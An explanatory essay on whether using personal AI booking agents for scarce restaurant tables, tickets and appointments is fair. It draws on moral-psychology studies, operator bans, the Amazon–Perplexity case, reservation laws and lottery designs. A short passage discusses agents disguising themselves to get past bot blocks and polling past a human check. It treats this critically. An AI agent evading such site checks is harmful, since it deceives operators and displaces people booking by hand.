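P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here U(0) is everyone's total welfare if nobody does the act, and U(n) is total welfare if all *n* people who would like to do it go ahead. The number τ sets how strongly the difference between U(0) and U(n) affects the verdict, and β sets which verdict people lean towards when there is no difference. The number *n* counts everyone who wants to do the act, even if few of them actually do.

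Suppose, for example, that during a release the booking site works with 50 agents but crashes with 100. The table compares the verdicts of two people. One asks what one more agent would change, and the other asks what would happen if everyone who wanted an agent used one.

| People who want an agent | People already using one | Judging by one more agent | Judging by everyone who wants one |
|---|---|---|---|
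| 10 | 0 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 300 | 0 | Acceptable | Wrong |
| 300 | 75 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 300 | 299 | Acceptable | Wrong |

When hardly anyone wanted a booking bot, a lone programmer who used one would have passed both tests. Now that millions of people have installed an assistant, the formula predicts that many people will condemn even the only person who uses one at a release, if they expect widespread use to do damage. It also predicts that they will still condemn its use when agents are everywhere and one more makes no difference.

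These predictions depend on the booking site crashing. If it stays up, 20 parties will eat no matter how many agents there are, and the release is more like the lake where the hook could do no harm. Agents could even raise total welfare by saving waiting time. So two people who reason this way can still disagree about agents, because one expects them to crash websites and lead restaurants to take bookings only by phone, while the other expects them to save a few hours.

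Participants considered how John's plan would affect others, as well as whether it would defeat itself. In another version, he runs a tour boat and wants to use a new engine oil that would kill the fish if all the fishermen used it too. John would lose nothing if the fish died, but 71% accepted his plan when the fishermen had no interest in the oil and only 42% when they did. By the same reasoning, an agent's user couldn't satisfy most people by pointing out that he would still have his 5% chance if everyone used an agent, because they would also want to know how everyone else would fare.

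People may not judge an agent by universalising at all. An agent that gets a table usually takes it from someone, whereas John's hook takes no fish from anybody. Levine and colleagues tested acts that are harmless when only a few people do them, and they leave open how often people universalise in other cases. They also asked people which explanations of various wrongs were convincing. For acts such as taking more fish than is sustainable, 77% of responses accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad". For acts such as refusing to share, only 29% accepted it, while 87% accepted "because that was unfair". Taking the last table by being faster seems closer to the sharing cases than to overfishing.

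People also differed a great deal. When 350 people judged the hook story with six different numbers of interested fishermen, 55% accepted John's plan every time and 18% rejected it every time. Only 27% changed their answer depending on the number of fishermen.

Even people who universalise, meaning they ask what would happen if everyone did the same, may imagine the result wrongly. *How do People Universalize?* explains that to picture a world where nobody respects queues, people must work out what each person would do while anticipating everyone else's actions. The paper compares models of how people might simplify this. In the restaurant example, 400 agents would put everyone back at a 5% chance, but few people would see this without doing the calculation.

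### Queues, lotteries and auctions

Researchers have also surveyed people about which way of handing out scarce goods is fairest. Kahneman and colleagues told 191 adults in the Vancouver area about a football team with too few tickets and asked them to rank three ways of selling the tickets by fairness.

| Method | Most fair | Least fair |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 68% | 7% |
| Lottery | 28% | 18% |
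| Auction | 4% | 75% |

The survey question was about tickets sold on the day of a game, and in 1986 the people answering it probably pictured a line outside the stadium. They may not feel the same about 400 people clicking at noon, which has more in common with the lottery that 28% preferred. The survey therefore may not support a critic who says that agents are destroying a queue people clearly prefer.

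UCLA Anderson Review reports six studies in which people judged buyers who got scarce goods with time, effort, money, connections or status. They thought a method fairest when it showed most clearly who wanted or needed the goods, and they believed that waiting did this. By that standard, a table booked with one text message should seem less fair than a table someone waited overnight on the pavement to get. Booking by hand with a click at noon should seem only slightly fairer than sending the text. Huang and colleagues found with their laboratory queue that the belief about waiting is not always correct.

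Paid agents could also arouse some of the dislike people feel toward auctions. McGraw Hill's *Ethical dilemmas* adapts another 1986 survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in which 74% of participants thought it unfair for a store to auction its last sought-after doll. A monthly fee for a faster agent is much milder than an auction. More importantly, participants were judging the store, and someone can object to the auction without thinking that a parent who bids is doing wrong.

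### Testing a single agent

None of these experiments and surveys covers one person who sends one agent for one table. A direct test could have participants read about a diner who uses her own account to get the last table at a restaurant that has never mentioned bots. Each participant would read one version, in which she clicked quickly, had a friend try for her, paid someone to do it, or sent an agent. The quick-click version is essential because people may dislike seeing anyone lose a table, so only the additional disapproval in the agent version would be about the agent.

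Further versions could change the agent's speed, the diner's reason for not booking by hand, the restaurant's policy and how many other people would like an agent. Participants would say whether the diner acted acceptably and whether they blamed her, the agent's developer or the restaurant. Researchers would need roughly 390 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting a drop in approval from 50% to 40%.

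People may react differently to a story than to losing something themselves. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, in *Flexibility in moral cognition*, used a video game in which characters collect water and sometimes have to stand in line for it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) went further and put people and AI agents in a game together. In its mixed experiment, 24 groups of 20 players chose between roads for 40 rounds, and 5, 10 or 15 of the players in each group were AI agents. The human players knew that some of the others were AI, but not how many or which ones, so they were in much the same position as someone booking by hand at noon.

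Researchers could use similar groups to study a release. In each round, 20 players would compete for a few places that were worth money, and some would have a fast agent. After each round, those who missed out could pay a small sum to cancel a winner's place. If they paid to cancel agent users' places more often than those of equally successful players who booked by hand, that would be good evidence of a norm against agents. It would be better evidence than a survey because players would have to give up money to enforce the norm.

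### What opinion can settle

Awad and colleagues say they study what people think is right, not what is right. Even if 80% of participants condemned the diner who used the agent, showing that she had wronged anyone would require a further argument.

People's opinions matter most where they help make the rule, as at a British bus stop. If nearly everyone at a release expected the others to book by hand, and everyone knew this, a person who quietly used an agent would be exploiting their trust. Private disapproval isn't enough, even if most people share it, because the agent's user couldn't know about a custom that nobody had expressed, and the others couldn't have been relying on it.

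Where there is no such custom, a majority's judgment is only as good as the reasons behind it. Some reasons look sound, such as a dislike of people who take advantage of others' restraint. Others are weaker, such as the belief that whoever waits longest must want the thing most. Survey results also depend on whom the researchers ask. People who usually book by hand at noon could lose bookings to agents, while a bus driver who has never been free at noon could benefit from using one.

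The same caution applies to a majority in favour. If most people have an agent in a few years and see nothing wrong with using it, that won't prove today's critics wrong. It will mean people at a release no longer expect one another to book by hand, so using an agent won't betray that expectation.

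## Whether the operator's rules and the law settle the matter

Where people at a release share no custom about software, the operator can give them a rule. Many people would say that this ends the argument, roughly as follows:

1. The restaurant owns its tables, so it may decide how people ask for them.
2. If it bans agents, a diner who uses one gets a table by forbidden means, which is cheating.
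3. If it admits agents, a diner who uses one gets a table by permitted means, so nobody else can complain.

The first step is sound for an ordinary business, and it explains why sending an agent could be fine at one restaurant and wrong at another. The other two steps are too strong. Cheating in a game wrongs the other players, but a diner who breaks a company's terms may have wronged only the company. And if someone objects to what the owner approved, pointing to the owner's approval doesn't answer the objection.

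### Who is wronged by a broken rule

A diner who accepts Resy's terms makes an agreement only with Resy. On the narrowest view, the investor whose agent tried to book 4 Charles Prime Rib wronged Resy but owed the other diners nothing.

But a rule can create a duty between customers if it exists for their benefit and they rely on it. Suppose a railway bans phone calls in the quiet carriage and passengers' own food in the dining car. Someone who makes a call in the quiet carriage wrongs the people sitting there, who chose it because of the rule. He wouldn't have wronged anyone by making the same call in the next carriage. If he eats a sandwich from home in the dining car, he costs the railway a sale, but the other passengers have no reason to mind.

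Who can excuse a rule-breaker depends on the rule. The railway can excuse the sandwich without anyone else's agreement. But if a guard privately tells one passenger that he may use his phone in the quiet carriage, the others still have a complaint, though part of it is now against the guard.

Resy's ban partly resembles both rules. In *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*, an article for Resy, Kwok mostly gives reasons that concern restaurants. Bots and brokers fail to show up four times as often as Resy's users in general, and cancel within 24 hours of the meal twice as often. Those figures have little to do with an investor who meant to eat the dinner himself. But two restaurateurs Kwok interviewed were also thinking of other diners. Faye Chen of Double Chicken Please charges a booking fee of $2.50 a person and says she is trying to "level the playing field".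 Sean Feeney, whose restaurants include Lilia, tries to give tables booked by suspected bots to people on the Notify list, because he thinks that is the fairest way. People who book by hand at these restaurants can reasonably say that the ban is partly for their benefit.

People who book by hand may not be relying on the operator's ban on agents. Few people read terms of service, and someone who has never heard of the ban can't be booking by hand because of it. So breaking the ban mainly wrongs the people covered by the argument from fair play, who would like to use an agent but comply with the ban. They can comply only if the operator has made the ban known.

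A rule-breaker also deserves less blame if he didn't know the rule. The investor found out about Resy's policy when Resy blocked him. If he used Instinct there again after Resy restored his account, he would have much less of an excuse.

### Bans at other companies

*Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, UA.News' summary of an October 2026 report in The Verge, lists several businesses besides restaurants and shops that are turning agents away. Whether breaking their rules could wrong other customers depends a good deal on whether one customer's purchase means another goes without.

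| Operator | Rule on agents | Does one customer's booking or purchase displace another's? |
|---|---|---|
| Resy | Blocks outside bots, but works with ChatGPT and Claude | Often, at sought-after restaurants |
| Delta Air Lines | Doesn't let agents book tickets | Sometimes, for the last cheap seats |
| Amazon | Blocks Meta's Muse and is suing Perplexity | Rarely, except for scarce products |
| Yelp | Admits only agents covered by its paid data licences | Not when someone is only looking up restaurants |
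| JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab | Block agents from customers' accounts, citing security | No |

A shopper who ignores Amazon's ban on Muse may wrong Amazon, but other shoppers have nothing to complain about, because when a Muse user buys a toaster, the next customer can usually buy the same one. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's stated objections, which are that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' passwords and bypasses the personalised parts of the shopping pages. Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon also has money at stake, because software doesn't look at advertisements, and Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 (NDTV Profit, *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*).

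Yelp's rule is even less like a rule of fairness between customers, because an agent is no slower when its developer pays for a licence.

VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026) reports Meta's answer to all these companies, which is that refusing a personal agent means refusing the customer behind it. That is usually an exaggeration, because most people can still book by hand. It is closer to the truth for someone whose disability makes the website unusable without an agent.

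### What Resy lets in

Resy blocked more than 830 million instances of bot traffic in the first three months of 2025, by its own count. That figure can't show how many people were using personal agents, because one program checking all day produces thousands of requests.

Resy has opened authorised channels for AI assistants. It says a ChatGPT user can ask for sushi for four tonight, see restaurants with tables available at that moment, then pick a time, enter their details and confirm the booking without leaving the conversation. The Claude connector does less. According to Resy, it shows restaurants and available tables, then sends the user to Resy's site or app to book or set a Notify alert. Anthropic's entry in Claude's directory, *Resy*, says users can "secure a table in seconds", which makes the connector sound more automatic than Resy's description does.

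Neither of Resy's announcements mentions early access or priority. When tables are released at noon, a ChatGPT user still has to read the times, choose one and confirm, just as in Resy's app, and also has to wait for the chatbot's answer. Someone with the app already open would probably be faster. These channels mainly help people who haven't decided where to eat, who seldom compete for the tables that are hardest to book.

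That makes Resy's policy more consistent than it first appears. Resy bans software that books while the user is away but allows software that helps a user who is present. Resy is open about allowing this help because it hopes for more bookings, but the effect on other diners is small.

If Resy let ChatGPT watch for tables and book them unattended, a ChatGPT user could beat people booking by hand as easily as Instinct's users can. The only difference between the two services would be that Resy had agreed to ChatGPT doing this.

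### Whether approval makes an advantage fair

If the operator approved booking agents, nobody could say that the ChatGPT user had broken the rules or was exploiting people who held back because of a ban. But approval wouldn't change anyone's chances of getting a table, because 20 agents would take all 20 tables whether or not they were allowed.

Resy already approves a bigger advantage than its AI channels offer. It holds some tables for people with an expensive American Express card. Suppose 40 of the 400 people who want the 20 tables have the card, and the restaurant sets aside five tables for them. Each cardholder then has about a 16% chance of a table, counting a second try for the other 15. Everyone else's chance falls from 5% to 3.8%, a drop about five times as large as a single forbidden agent would cause.

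The cardholders don't seem to have done anything wrong. The restaurant doesn't owe anyone a table, and it has chosen to favour certain customers, as restaurants have always favoured regulars. The people left out may find this snobbish and eat elsewhere. But if the restaurant tells everyone that its tables go to whoever asks first while keeping five back, it misleads the people who get up early to try. Their complaint is against the restaurant or Resy, and the cardholders may not know that anyone was misled.

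So it matters more whether the operator is open about an advantage than whether it makes money from it. Its motives are still a reason to doubt what it says about fairness. American Express bought Resy in 2019 and agreed in 2024 to buy a rival, Tock, for $400 million, which Gutierrez (2024) said could benefit its cardholders. The newsletter editor Marco Shalma told Valinsky that whoever controls reservations can influence demand "across entire cities". The founder of Dorsia, which charges members for access to tables, calls bots and resellers a plague and wants to ban them. Dorsia's business grew by 35% after New York restricted resale, according to Fox Business.

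It also matters who gives the approval. The restaurant owns the tables, but the platform runs the booking system, and they may disagree. Rachel Lorn, who runs the dining room at Mawn in Philadelphia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she would like to ban the woman who offered its tables for sale, but OpenTable gives restaurants no way to ban a particular diner. If a platform let in agents that a restaurant didn't want, it would do so without the owner's authority, and the argument from ownership would count against the agents.

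A public body has less freedom than a restaurant to favor some customers. A parks agency manages campsites for all residents, so it can't make unequal chances fair by signing a contract with an AI company. A resident who lost a campsite to a subscriber's approved agent would have a better complaint against the agency than against the subscriber, who used a booking method the agency allowed.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

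A ban matters more if a court will enforce it. The main American case so far is about shopping, but the judges had to decide whether the user or the developer is visiting the website, and booking agents raise the same question.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store without permission, which they would not be given. Perplexity declined to add an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against unauthorised computer access, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to stop, but Perplexity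 appealed and the order never took effect.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned her order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the CFAA applies to a person who gains access. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

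The ruling helps defenders of booking agents less than the word "tool" suggests. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in these computer-crime laws and said they were not setting up a new legal regime for agents. In a footnote they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If an agent is only a tool, the person using it is responsible for what it does, and Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, asks where the decision leaves those users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them.

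The ruling may also apply poorly to Instinct. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on Comet working through the user's own device, with no direct connection between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's. Instinct runs its browser in the cloud, so a court could decide that its developer, rather than the user, is visiting Resy, although no court has yet ruled on that.

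The appeals court refused on 10 September to change the result, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, and around the same time it blocked Muse. Muse users now see a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). The courts have not yet finally decided whether a company can stop its customers from using an agent, and Amazon can still try to block agents with its own software.

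### What the statutes forbid

Legislators have dealt with some automated booking directly. The best-known American law is the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act. It forbids anyone to bypass security measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted purchase limits or "to maintain the integrity of posted online ticket purchasing order rules". It also forbids anyone to sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the bypassing or should have known about it.

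The Act's wording about order comes closest to a law against queue-jumping. Suppose a ticket site announces that it will serve people in the order in which they enter an online waiting room. A buyer who uses software to bypass the waiting room appears to violate the Act even if he wants one ticket for himself, because the ban on circumvention doesn't depend on resale. Using software to fill in the form in half a second isn't circumvention if the buyer has waited until the site admits him.

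But the Act covers only tickets to public events, such as concerts and matches, at venues that hold more than 200 people. Restaurant tables, campsites and clinic appointments fall outside it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act along with state attorneys general, first used it in 2021 against three New York ticket brokers. In August 2025 it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker it accused of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to get around purchase limits. A month later it sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, partly for allegedly letting brokers exceed those limits. All these cases concern people who bought tickets in bulk to resell them.

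New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, regulates only the trade in restaurant reservations. It bars people from listing or selling them on a website or app without a written agreement with the restaurant, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Restaurants and the booking sites they authorise may still charge what they like for a reservation. Philadelphia's law, which the mayor signed in January 2026, fines third-party websites $1,000 per violation for selling reservations without the restaurant's consent. That law wouldn't have stopped the woman who offered her Mawn bookings in a private Facebook group.

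Agents may make it harder to distinguish selling a reservation from selling help with getting one. Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025) reported that Appointment Trader, a marketplace for reservations, planned to test New York's law with AI. Its founder, Jonas Frey, has since been moving towards a concierge model, in which a buyer asks for a particular table and someone tries to get it. A company that charges a monthly fee for an agent can say that it sells software and the diner makes the booking. That seems a fair description of a general assistant like Instinct, but less so of an app that charges for each hard-to-get table.

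The UK has gone further with driving tests, which learners in many places wait months to take. In November 2025 the government announced that from spring 2026 only learners could book and manage their tests. It wanted to stop businesses from collecting test slots with software and reselling them, but the rule also stops driving instructors from booking for their pupils. It is harder to say whether a learner may use an AI agent from her own account. She has booked the test herself if the agent is a tool, as the American judges said of Comet, but someone else has booked it for her if the agent is more like a hired assistant.

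| Conduct | BOTS Act, for event tickets | New York and Philadelphia laws, for tables | UK rule, for driving tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting faster at a release | Only if the software gets past a protected limit or order | No | Only if someone other than the learner books |
| Watching for cancellations | Only if the software gets past a protected limit or order | No | Only if someone other than the learner books |
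| Holding several places | Only by circumventing a posted limit | Only when a website or app lists or sells them | Yes, when a business books them |
| Getting round a limit or a check | Yes, if the check protects a posted limit or order | No | Only if someone other than the learner books |
| Altering another person's place | Not in itself | No | Yes |

None of these laws forbids a diner to use an agent to book one table that he means to use. A concertgoer who bypasses an online waiting room to get one ticket is at greater legal risk, and so perhaps is the learner who uses an agent. The lack of a ban on diners' personal agents is weak evidence that legislators think them fair, because New York's legislators were responding to resale and empty tables at a time when few diners had an agent.

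### When the operator has made no rule

Many operators have neither banned nor welcomed booking agents, so users have to guess what the operator wants by looking at security checks and limits that may have been set up for other reasons.

A bot check shows that the operator doesn't want software to pass the check by itself, but not that the operator has considered and rejected personal agents. In 2023, BNN Bloomberg reported that Tock had started asking users to tick a box to verify that they were real people, and that Resy used such boxes too. VirasoroVirtual reports that Chris Canal, who runs the AI security evaluator EquiStamp, told The Verge that websites set up many of these defences against programs that try to scam or hack them, and that personal agents also set them off.

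The user can respect that by ticking the box himself. If the box comes just before the booking, and he reads and confirms the details, he is doing much the same as a ChatGPT user on Resy. If he ticks it once at login and then leaves the agent polling all night, his answer was true when he gave it, but he is getting around the purpose of the question.

A block is harder to interpret. Some users say their agents have stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, though they knew of no ban announced by either company. Fingerprint's detection software labels the agent Instinct "bad", but Fingerprint says the label means only that the agent doesn't declare its identity, and that most of Instinct's users are real customers running errands. Someone whose agent is blocked can reasonably try again by hand, but if he has the agent disguise itself better, he can no longer say he didn't know it was unwelcome.

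Someone who uses an agent to book one table keeps to a limit of one booking per person, because the limit only covers quantity. OpenTable allows a diner one booking for personal use per mealtime, but has separate programmes for administrative assistants and concierges who book for several people. This suggests that OpenTable accepts bookings made on someone else's behalf as long as it knows who is making them. An agent's user could take this as a reason for the agent to identify itself, but it isn't permission to use one.

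Someone who keeps to the letter of a limit may also defeat its purpose. The 11 Mawn bookings were for different days, so the woman who held them may never have exceeded OpenTable's limit, although trying to sell them broke its separate rule against resale. ResDiary's *General Terms and Conditions of Service* ban accounts registered by bots. A diner who opened his own account doesn't break that rule by booking with an agent, but the rule doesn't show that ResDiary approves of agents.

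An announced release time sets when people may start booking. If that time is noon, an agent breaks the rule by finding a way to book at 11.59, but not by booking at noon. Some operators know how fast their tables go. Lorn releases about 650 at noon on the first of each month and watches them sell out in seconds. She told the Inquirer that there isn't much she can do with so few seats. An operator that keeps releasing tables this way may be putting up with fast booking only because it has no practical way to prevent it.

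A diner who isn't sure whether a small restaurant allows booking agents can phone or email to ask. If he avoids asking because he expects a refusal, he already has a fairly good idea that the restaurant objects. But a large booking platform or a parks agency may take weeks to answer, and by then the places will be gone.

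## Whether holding back makes sense while others use agents

Someone who decides not to use a booking agent can't stop others from using one. She may hold back because the restaurant bans agents or because she thinks they are unfair, and then lose the table to someone who uses one anyway. Whether holding back makes sense depends on how much she gives up and who gets the table instead.

### What each person gains from an agent

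In the example of 20 tables and 400 people, suppose a table is worth *v* to each diner beyond the price of the meal, and using an agent for one release costs *c*. Agents still always come first, but *k* is now the number of other people who have one.

An agent is worth having if it raises a diner's chance of a table by more than *c* / *v*. While *k* is below 20, the increase is 380 / (400 − *k*), which is at least 95 percentage points. Once *k* reaches 20, the increase is 20 / (*k* + 1), which shrinks as *k* grows but is still five points when all 399 others have agents. So if *c* is less than 0.05*v*, she does better with an agent however many others have one.

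The table shows the average gain for a diner when a restaurant table is worth $100 and an agent costs $2.

| Other people with agents | By hand | With an agent, after paying $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | $98.00 |
| 10 | $2.56 | $98.00 |
| 20 | 0 | $93.24 |
| 99 | 0 | $18.00 |
| 399 | 0 | $3.00 |

All 400 people therefore have a reason to get an agent. Once they all have one, each again has a 5% chance, worth $5, but has paid $2 for the agent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get shorter sentences if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

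The first 20 people with agents gain nearly $100 each, at the expense of people who book by hand. Later users gain only at the expense of other agent users. As long as no more than 285 people have agents, those who do are still better off than if nobody had one. With 286 or more, they are worse off, but anyone who gives up their agent gets nothing.

If an agent costs $10 instead of $2, only about 200 people will use one, because at that point each user's 10% chance of a table is worth $10. Together they spend $2,000 competing for 20 tables worth $2,000 in total, and the other 200 people get nothing.

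Real prices are often low enough for the dilemma to arise. The cheapest plan at Spot, a table-finding service whose prices ynet reported, costs $1.50 a release for someone who tries for ten tables a month. This price is below the 5% mark for any table worth more than $30. A general assistant that someone already uses for other errands costs almost nothing extra.

An operator can raise the cost of using an agent by enforcing a ban. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of losing an account worth $200, the ban adds an average of $10 to the cost of an attempt. That would deter the last of the 400 people to consider an agent, who stands to gain $5, but not the first, who stands to gain $95.

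This calculation leaves out the trouble of booking by hand. If logging in early and waiting costs a diner $4 of her time, she gains only $1 on average when everyone books by hand, but $3 when everyone has an agent. In that case everyone is better off with agents, so there is no dilemma. The time saved is a serious point in favour of agents, but it applies only to the first round of adoption. Once everyone has a $2 agent, one person can pay $20 for a faster one and get a table every time, even though the faster agent saves no additional time. Keiwan Wind of McMaster University described this kind of loop to Isaacs: some people gain an advantage from agents, others feel they have to keep up, and eventually people can hardly take part without one.

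### What one person's restraint achieves

Suppose ten people have agents and one of them decides to book by hand. Her chance of a table falls from 100% to 2.8%. The other nine agent users gain nothing, because they were already sure of a table. The chance she gives up is spread across the 390 people who were already booking by hand, and each of their chances rises from 2.56% to 2.81%.

If 100 people use agents to compete for 20 tables and one of them stops, her 20% chance of getting a table is split among the other 99, who each gain about 0.2 percentage points. Her restraint helps only other agent users unless there are 20 or fewer of them in total, counting her, in which case it helps people who book by hand.

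A cancellation frees only one table, so if a second agent is also looking for it, one user's restraint barely helps people booking by hand. Two agents that each check every 18 seconds, at unrelated times, will find the table after six seconds on average. If one user switches hers off, the other agent will find it after nine seconds on average.

Agents also fail sometimes, so restraint can still help people booking by hand even as more agents compete. If each agent gets a table only half the time, 30 of them take about 15 tables. One user who stops then gives up about half a table on average, nearly all of it to people booking by hand. But she can't know whether five agents or 500 are trying for the same tables. Her restraint might well benefit other agent users most at 4 Charles Prime Rib, where Resy has blocked many accounts for using bots, but it would probably benefit people booking by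 hand most at a swimming school in a small town.

### Whether anyone must disarm alone

Agent users can argue that nobody has to book by hand while everyone else uses agents. Thomas Hobbes made a general version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that someone who keeps his promises when nobody else does only makes himself prey to others. On this view, fairness means sharing a burden, and someone who holds back alone carries all of it.

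The usual reply is that other people's unfairness doesn't excuse one's own. If most customers at an unattended farm stall take eggs without paying, the next customer still has to pay, because not paying would add to the farmer's loss.

The argument against giving up an agent while others keep theirs is weakest when agents are few, and much stronger once they outnumber the tables. When there are ten agents, an eleventh takes nearly a whole table from people who book by hand. Those people have nothing left to lose to one more agent when there are already 100, so the loss falls on other agent users, who have little reason to complain.

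Even then, people who book by hand can have another complaint. Each of the 100 agent users has a 20% chance only because the other 300 people don't have agents. If some of those 300 are holding back because the restaurant asked them to, the agent users still benefit from their restraint, even though one agent user stopping wouldn't help the people holding back. A diner who only wanted to keep her old 5% chance could send her agent to one release in four. Hardly anyone would do that, and someone who sends an agent every time gets a better chance than she had before.

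Diners can't see who else is holding back, so they can hardly agree to do it together. Wind told Isaacs that consumers can't solve a problem like this individually, and that operators should change how they share out scarce places.

### Speed races in financial markets

Financial traders have been through a similar race. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied two investments that follow the same index of American shares: a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices are closely correlated over a minute but barely correlated over a millisecond. When the future's price jumps, a trader who reaches the New York exchange before the fund's price catches up can make an almost riskless profit. Traders spent heavily on speed, and between 2005 and 2011 the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each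 one stayed about the same.

Tiny leads are valuable because the exchange handles orders continuously, one at a time. Whoever arrives first takes the whole profit, even if a rival is only a millionth of a second behind. Budish and his co-authors proposed collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then handling them together in an auction. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than a rival would benefit only if the news broke in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which would happen about one time in a thousand. Otherwise both orders would be in the same auction, and the traders would have to compete on price.

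Likewise, a noon release of tables rewards even a tiny head start because the booking system handles requests one at a time. The remedy has to be adapted, though, because diners usually can't offer more for a table. A restaurant that collects their requests needs another way to choose among them, such as a random draw.

### Drawing names

A restaurant could accept requests from noon until midnight and then draw 20 at random. An agent that applied half a second after noon would have the same chance as a bus driver who applied at nine in the evening. The window has to be long, because a ten-second one would remove most of an agent's lead but still shut out anyone who couldn't be at a screen at noon.

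A draw also has drawbacks. Diners have to wait until midnight to find out whether they need a babysitter. As with a free waiting list, people who barely want a table will enter, and if 1,000 people enter, each has a 2% chance. A draw also rewards extra entries. If one person's agent entered under ten names against 399 people with one entry each, that person would have about a 40% chance of a table. The restaurant would have to limit each person to one entry and check names at the door.

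Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, designed a draw for public offices after Germany's Foreign Office told them about a black market in visa appointments. People had paid up to $500 at German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. Scalpers used software to book every slot under false names. When they found a buyer, they cancelled the booking and instantly rebooked the slot in the buyer's name. The Foreign Office tried adding slots and delaying the return of cancelled ones, but the scalpers carried on.

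In the proposed batch system, the office collects applications for a period such as a day, then allocates the slots at random. It adds any cancelled slot to the next draw. Scalpers can still flood the draw with false names, but they can't transfer a slot to a customer. Customers have the same chance if they apply directly, so they have no reason to pay a scalper.

Hakimov and colleagues tested this with 240 participants at the Technical University of Berlin. In each group, three or five people sought four appointments, and an appointment was worth between 50 and 100 points to each of them. A sixth participant could pay 150 points to enter the market as a scalper. The table gives results from the later rounds, when everyone had tried both systems. Its payoffs are adjusted for the shortage when five people wanted four appointments.

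| System | People seeking four slots | Scalpers who entered | Average payoff for seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 5 | 79% | 37 points |
| First-come-first-served | 3 | 47% | 55 points |
| Batch | 5 | 20.5% | 69 points |
| Batch | 3 | 7.5% | 74 points |

With five seekers, scalpers made an average of about 23 points a round under first-come-first-served and lost about 23 under the batch system. Both systems filled around 90% of the slots. Scalping slightly favoured people who valued the appointments more, because they were more willing to pay.

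This is good evidence that a draw can drive out resellers, but less direct evidence about personal agents. The experiment's rules allowed scalpers to take every slot before anyone else could, so it didn't test how fast software really is. An identity check wouldn't stop someone from using an agent to book in his own name, but it wouldn't need to, because the agent would get him only one entry in the draw, like everyone else.

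The batch system also makes it pointless to check for cancellations 200 times an hour, because a cancelled slot goes into a draw that anyone can enter. This suits a visa office better than a restaurant. If a diner cancels an eight o'clock table at five, the restaurant can't wait until the next day to fill it. It could alert everyone interested, accept replies for 15 minutes and then draw a name, but anyone who couldn't check their phone in that time would need an agent to take part.

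The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that the system probably won't work where staff can't check identities, as at major concerts and sports events. Some simpler remedies may not work either. A restaurant might keep its release times secret so that nobody could prepare, but Hakimov and colleagues point out that this can help scalpers, whose software checks constantly for openings. They also considered a refundable deposit, which makes scalping less profitable but doesn't end it. A deposit would do little to deter people who use an agent to book a table for themselves and intend to show up.

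### Inviting people in turn

A draw can decide the order in which people choose, instead of assigning each person a place. Noda and Okada (2024), in *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects*, compare a random order with systems that favour whoever makes the most effort. They find that competition becomes harder to justify as the variety of places grows, because someone who chooses late can often still find one she likes. In one of their calculations, with twice as many people as places, a random order did better once there were at least three kinds of place.

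Noda and Okada conclude that racing for places can be most wasteful when the places are sought-after. In the extreme case, where everyone agrees on what each place is worth, the effort of competing uses up the entire value of the places. The same thing happens when 200 diners spend a total of $2,000 on agents to compete for tables worth $2,000.

For vaccine appointments, Noda and Okada propose that people register in advance and that the authority invite them in order of priority, breaking ties at random. Each person then chooses from the remaining slots. An agent can't move its user up the order, but it can still book the best times before other people invited at the same moment, so they recommend inviting only a few people at once.

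Inviting people in small batches takes longer. A restaurant that invited one person at a time and gave each a day to reply could take 20 days to fill 20 tables. If it gave each person only ten minutes, it would skip people who were driving or at work.

### Serving the latest arrival first

Platz and Østerdal (2017), in *The Curse of the First-in-first-out Queue Discipline*, consider a service that opens at a set time and eventually serves everyone, such as a doctor's phone line in the morning. Nobody can line up before it opens. The people in their model are all alike and want to be served early with little waiting. Among rules that never leave the service idle while someone is waiting, serving people in order of arrival makes them worst off, and serving the latest arrival first makes them best off.

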